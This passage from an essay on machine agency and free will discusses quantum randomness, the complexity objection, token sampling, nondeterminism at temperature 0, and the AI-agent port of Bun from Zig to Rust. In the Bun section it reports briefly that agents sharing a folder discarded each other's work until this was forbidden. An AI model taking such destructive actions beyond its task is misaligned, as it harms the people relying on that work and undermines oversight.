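Neven, Read and Rees (2021) proposed a quantum machine in *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* One part would prepare a quantum state that, they argue, might feel pleasant to the machine, and a second part would use error correction to protect that state. A neural network would then learn to classify patterns, and its mistakes would disturb the state. They conjecture that such a machine would learn better than one with nothing to protect, but they left building it for future work.

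They accept that a die does not provide agency. A child who always picks vanilla ice cream acts on her preference, even though anyone can predict her, while a child whose flavour depends on a die does not get to choose. Like Aaronson, they therefore look for uncertainty without known odds. Measuring 100 quantum bits can give about 10³⁰ different results. After about 1,000 operations on them, no computer could calculate the full set of odds. Estimating the odds by experiment is also infeasible, because one run for each possible result would take about 40 million billion years at a million runs a second. An outside observer therefore can't rule out that some preference affected the result.

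This is weaker than the uncertainty Aaronson had in mind, because quantum theory still gives every result a definite probability, and the obstacle is the size of the calculation needed to find it. Neven and colleagues also treat every force in nature as expressing a preference, and agency as a general property of matter. If they are right, an ordinary chip also has agency, so agency does not require a quantum processor.

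| Source of random numbers | Can the owner repeat a run? | Who could foretell the numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-random generator | Yes, from the seed | Anyone with the seed |
| Quantum coin | Only from a recording | Nobody, on the standard view, though the odds are known |
| Circuit of 100 quantum bits | Only from a recording | Nobody, and nobody can calculate all the odds |

A machine could use any of these sources to vary its behaviour. The two quantum sources keep its numbers secret from a better-informed opponent, but they don't give it better options or better judgement.

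### The objection from complexity

Other critics think digital machines can't match brains however they get their random numbers. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, divide the world into logic systems and complex systems. They class everything engineers build, even neural networks, as logic systems. These have a fixed set of variables and stable long-run statistics, and they work the same way in any suitable surroundings. Complex systems, such as a group of children in a playground, acquire new variables, have no stable statistics and change with their surroundings.

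1. An intelligent agent has to cope with open environments, which are full of complex systems.
2. To build such an agent, engineers need a mathematical model of how it will interact with them.
3. Nobody can model a complex system well enough, because its variables change and past records are not a representative sample of what it will do next.
4. So nobody can build an intelligent agent, not even one as intelligent as a bee.

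In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argued that human-level intelligence would require emulating the human brain, a complex system, in software. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that they had shown at most that known kinds of model fail. To establish impossibility, they would have to rule out every other kind of model, and they offer no proof of that.

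Rapaport also argues that a machine doesn't need to emulate a brain by going through the same internal steps. A simulation that produces the same behaviour by other means would do. He points out that there is no generic brain to copy. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine has only to fall within it. Similarly, a self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than people do, but it doesn't need a mathematical proof that it will never crash.

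Jeffrey Heninger, whose argument about chaos at every scale of the brain came up earlier, also raises a more modest doubt. Neurons behave very differently from bits, and he thinks the differences may matter for some of what brains do. He draws a comparison with quantum computers, which can factor large numbers far faster than any known method on ordinary machines, so a computer's parts can matter. But mathematicians had identified the calculation that makes factoring easy before anyone had a quantum computer to run it on. Nobody has yet named a calculation that intelligence needs, that neurons do quickly and that chips can't do efficiently.

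### One person's future and the right sort of answer

The strength of the objection from chaos depends largely on what the machine is supposed to reproduce. In 1950 Turing considered the objection that the nervous system is continuous and a digital computer is not. He agreed that a small error in the size of a nerve impulse could make a large difference later. He replied with the example of the differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine that gave slightly inexact answers. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for the value of π. But it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

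The chaotic rule 4*x*(1 − *x*) illustrates the same point. Two copies with slightly different starting values soon have different values at each step but keep the same long-run frequencies. If a chess player's brain is chaotic, a digital model of it might soon make different moves from hers and yet win as many games. Chaos may prevent a machine from reproducing one person's exact future, but it doesn't stop the machine from behaving the same way in general or being as competent.

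Landgrebe and Smith could answer that this works for the rule only because its long-run statistics are stable, and that those of people and playgrounds are not. That is a fair answer to the example, but it also applies to bees and people. A bee finds its way around a meadow it can't predict exactly, and a teacher manages a playground without a model of where each child will run, so intelligent behaviour can't require exact prediction.

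Later evidence also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's 2021 forecast that programs trained on recorded conversations would soon fail to meet people's basic expectations of a conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was which. When they told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. But Landgrebe and Smith were writing about longer conversations, which this test did not cover.

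### How a language model picks a word

A language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network first calculates a score for every possible next token, and this step involves no random numbers. A formula called softmax then turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

*p*_*i* = e^(*z*_*i*/*T*) ÷ Σ_*j* e^(*z*_*j*/*T*).

*T* is the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours high-scoring tokens. Suppose there are three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

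| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A temperature of 0 would require dividing by zero, so in practice the program always takes the token with the highest score at that setting. At higher temperatures it draws a number between 0 and 1 to decide. If the number is 0.72, at temperature 1 it picks the second token, whose share runs from 0.665 to 0.910. At temperature 0.5 the same number gives the first token, whose share runs from 0 to 0.867.

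These numbers normally come from a pseudo-random generator, so the same scores and the same seed give the same text. This is harder to arrange when a server answers many people at once. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a solution for SGLang, an open-source program that runs language models. Each request can have its own seed. From the seed, the program calculates a number *u* between 0 and 1 for every token, adds −ln(−ln *u*) to that token's score and picks the token with the highest total. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and *u* values of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the totals are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the program picks the second token. Over many seeds, it picks each token with the probability softmax gives at temperature 1, but repeating a request with the same seed gives the same pick.

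### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even with the temperature set to 0. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this to how servers add numbers.

1. Computers keep a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The total depends on the order of addition.
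2. A server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up long sums.
3. The same question can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.
4. If the top two scores are almost equal, a tiny change puts the other token first, and the text continues from there.

When the lab's researchers added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, they got 102 different totals.

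Many engineers had blamed the variation on a race between the chip's parallel processors, whose numbers were added in the order they finished. The lab found that such races play no part when a typical model generates text. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave identical results each time. The server is deterministic, in the engineers' sense, given *all* the requests it receives. The variation is noise to a single user because she can't see the other requests.

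To measure how much a model's answers vary at temperature 0, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, an account of the test, reports 80 different answers, all beginning with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. The most common answer appeared 78 times, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The researchers then made the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

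This first version made the model 61.5 per cent slower, and LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34 per cent. In LMSYS's tests, one set of prompts produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials with the ordinary software, but only one output with the deterministic version.

Small rounding differences matter most for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that differences in the first few tokens can grow into different arguments. For one such model at temperature 0, changing the batch size and the number and type of chips altered its accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. This resembles the extra spike that spread through a rat's cortex, except that picking a token usually removes the rounding error, because the same token wins by a clear margin. The error changes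 the text only when the top tokens are nearly tied.

### What sampling adds

Sampling is clearly useful in training. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times and a program marks each answer. Training makes an answer more likely if its mark is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If one of four answers is right, the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and the differences from the average are 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each of the others. If the model gave the same answer four times, all the differences would be zero and it would learn nothing from the question.

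This method needs variation among the answers, but the variation can be deterministic. LMSYS and its partners trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO at a temperature above 0, using seeds and fixed arithmetic. Two training runs produced identical curves. The model explored a variety of answers in the first run and the same answers in the second.

Accidental noise from rounding can do harm. Reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate answers and another to adjust the model. The two round differently, so the second program learns from answers that its own version of the model would have given with slightly different probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab found that training could become unstable unless the researchers corrected for this difference. When they made the two programs agree exactly, training was stable without the correction, and the only variation left was the helpful kind that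 the designers had chosen and could account for.

Sampling also helps with hard problems if something can check or compare the answers. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its model R1-Zero scored 71.0 per cent on problems from a mathematics competition with single answers, and 86.7 per cent with the most common of 64 answers to each problem. At temperature 0 with fixed arithmetic, all 64 answers to a problem would have been the same.

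In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem, but that the original models solved more problems when given a large number of attempts. Training seems to have concentrated the models' attempts on approaches that usually worked, leaving out some that worked occasionally. Varied attempts are therefore valuable. A list of seeds can supply that variety, and so could a program that instructed the model to try a different method each time.

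### Half a million lines of code

In May 2026, a group of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, translated most of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun runs JavaScript code and had more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published two months later by Bun's creator, describes the work. Before the translation, Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, and many of its crashes came from memory-handling mistakes that Rust detects before a program runs.

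Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the model Claude running at once. One copy translated a file, and at least two others, which saw only the proposed changes, looked for errors in them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first full translation took about two days, but none of it compiled, and the copies needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 errors. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks.

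The agents' individual actions also made a difference. In one case the translated code passed a block of memory to another program to close, then released it too early. The code compiled without errors, but a reviewing agent noticed that the memory would be released twice, which could have crashed Bun, and the code was changed. Some of the agents' influence was unwelcome. In an early trial, agents working in the same folder ran commands that set aside or discarded each other's work, until Sumner had their instructions changed to forbid such commands.

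Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming tool, has run on the new version since 17 June and starts 10 per cent faster on Linux. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so an outside check is useful. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files and a version of Bun that had not yet had a regular release. This confirms that people are using the code, but not how good it is or how much credit the agents deserve.

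Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year, which he did not consider a realistic option. If he is right, then for the outcome "Bun runs on Rust by July 2026",

P(outcome | do(run the agents)) − P(outcome | do(don't run them))

was close to 1. Sumner chose the goal, spent hours planning with Claude and watched the workflows for most of the 11 days, so his influence was large as well. The two don't compete, since without either of them the port would probably not have happened.

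### Repeating the work with a fixed seed

The port shows that machines built from digital parts can have large effects, but it does not by itself show that they can do so without randomness. Deployed language models normally sample their tokens, so the agents almost certainly did too. The load on the servers changed their arithmetic, and small differences in timing affected which agent finished first and what the others then saw. Computers also often seed their random number generators from physical events, such as the exact timing of signals. Someone who thinks influence needs indeterminism could say that some of this was real chance and that the agents depended on it.

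An experiment could test that defence, and it would be easier with an open model and a smaller program than Bun.

1. Save the original code, the model, the instructions and every software tool in a fixed version.
2. Give each request to the model a seed from a list published in advance, and use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.
3. Fix the order in which agents take turns, and replace the clock and the internet with recordings. If people step in, record what they type and replay it at the same point.
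4. Do the whole job twice and check that every file and message matches exactly.
5. Repeat the job with many other lists of seeds, and again with digits from a quantum device, and compare how often the finished program passes its tests.
6. As a control, run the agents but discard their changes.

If the runs in step 4 matched and produced a working program, a process with no open choices inside it would have translated the code, so the translation would not have needed chance. The control would confirm that the translation depended on what the agents did. These results would not show that the whole world is deterministic, since a cosmic ray might have struck a chip but happened not to.

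Step 5 could never show that the two kinds of digits produce exactly equal success rates. If both succeeded in about 90 of 100 runs, the true rates might still differ by about 8 percentage points. With 10,000 runs of each kind, the margin would shrink to less than 1 point. There is also a theoretical reason to expect no difference. If the agents succeeded noticeably more often with quantum digits, their success rate could be used to distinguish a pseudo-random generator's output from real chance. Cryptographers believe that no feasible computation can do this with their best generators, and porting a program is a feasible computation. The belief is unproven, but it has survived decades of attempts to break such generators.

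LMSYS's two matching training runs already come close to step 4 on a smaller scale, although they changed only a model, not software that people use. In 2025, LMSYS's software did not yet support large models that divide their work among specialized parts.

### Whether such machines have free will

Someone who accepts that a fixed-seed agent could translate Bun may still deny that it would be acting freely. In a 2025 article, *Can AI Systems Have Free Will?*, Christian List argued that an AI system has free will in a practical sense if our best explanation of what it does has to treat it as an agent with goals, alternatives to choose between and control over its actions. Its algorithms need not be indeterministic, nor its behaviour unpredictable. This applies his general view that options can be open at the level of psychology even when they are closed at the level of physics.

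Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychologist, applied similar conditions to two machines in the same year. One was Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the game Minecraft. It sets itself goals, writes small programs to achieve them and keeps those that work. The other was an imaginary military drone. Martela concluded that both have what he calls functional free will, because we can't understand or predict what they do without assuming they have goals and choose between options. He distinguishes this from physical free will, which would require the laws of nature to leave the choice open. He also thinks free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

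The agents that ported Bun are at least plausible candidates. "The reviewer rejected the change because the memory would be released twice" is a useful explanation, and it predicts that the reviewer would have objected to the same mistake in another file. An explanation in terms of the numbers inside the network would be complete but far too long to use.

Critics can reply that a useful way of talking about a machine need not describe what it is really like. People say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, for example. List answers that we do not need to speak of goals to explain a thermostat, because a one-line rule explains everything it does. But how much we need to speak of goals depends partly on the limits of our understanding. If researchers found a simple account of how language models write code, a model might no longer count as having free will under List's test, even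 though the model had not changed. This seems to be a weakness in the test, although a similar discovery about people would raise the same problem.

Incompatibilists can object that, with the seed, code and inputs held fixed, the agent can produce only one text, and anyone with the files could confirm this by repeatedly restarting the agent. *No Easy Compatibilism* made the same objection to List's view of people, although nobody can rewind a person to check. List would say that we should not hold the seed fixed, just as we should not hold fixed the position of a molecule in a brain.

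Neither side's verdict depends on the temperature setting. List and Martela do not require randomness, so on their view lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 would not remove an agent's free will as long as its behaviour still needed the same kind of explanation. Steward requires an open future, but she also holds that chance among a thing's parts does not make it an agent, so on her view connecting the model to a radioactive source would not be enough to make it one.
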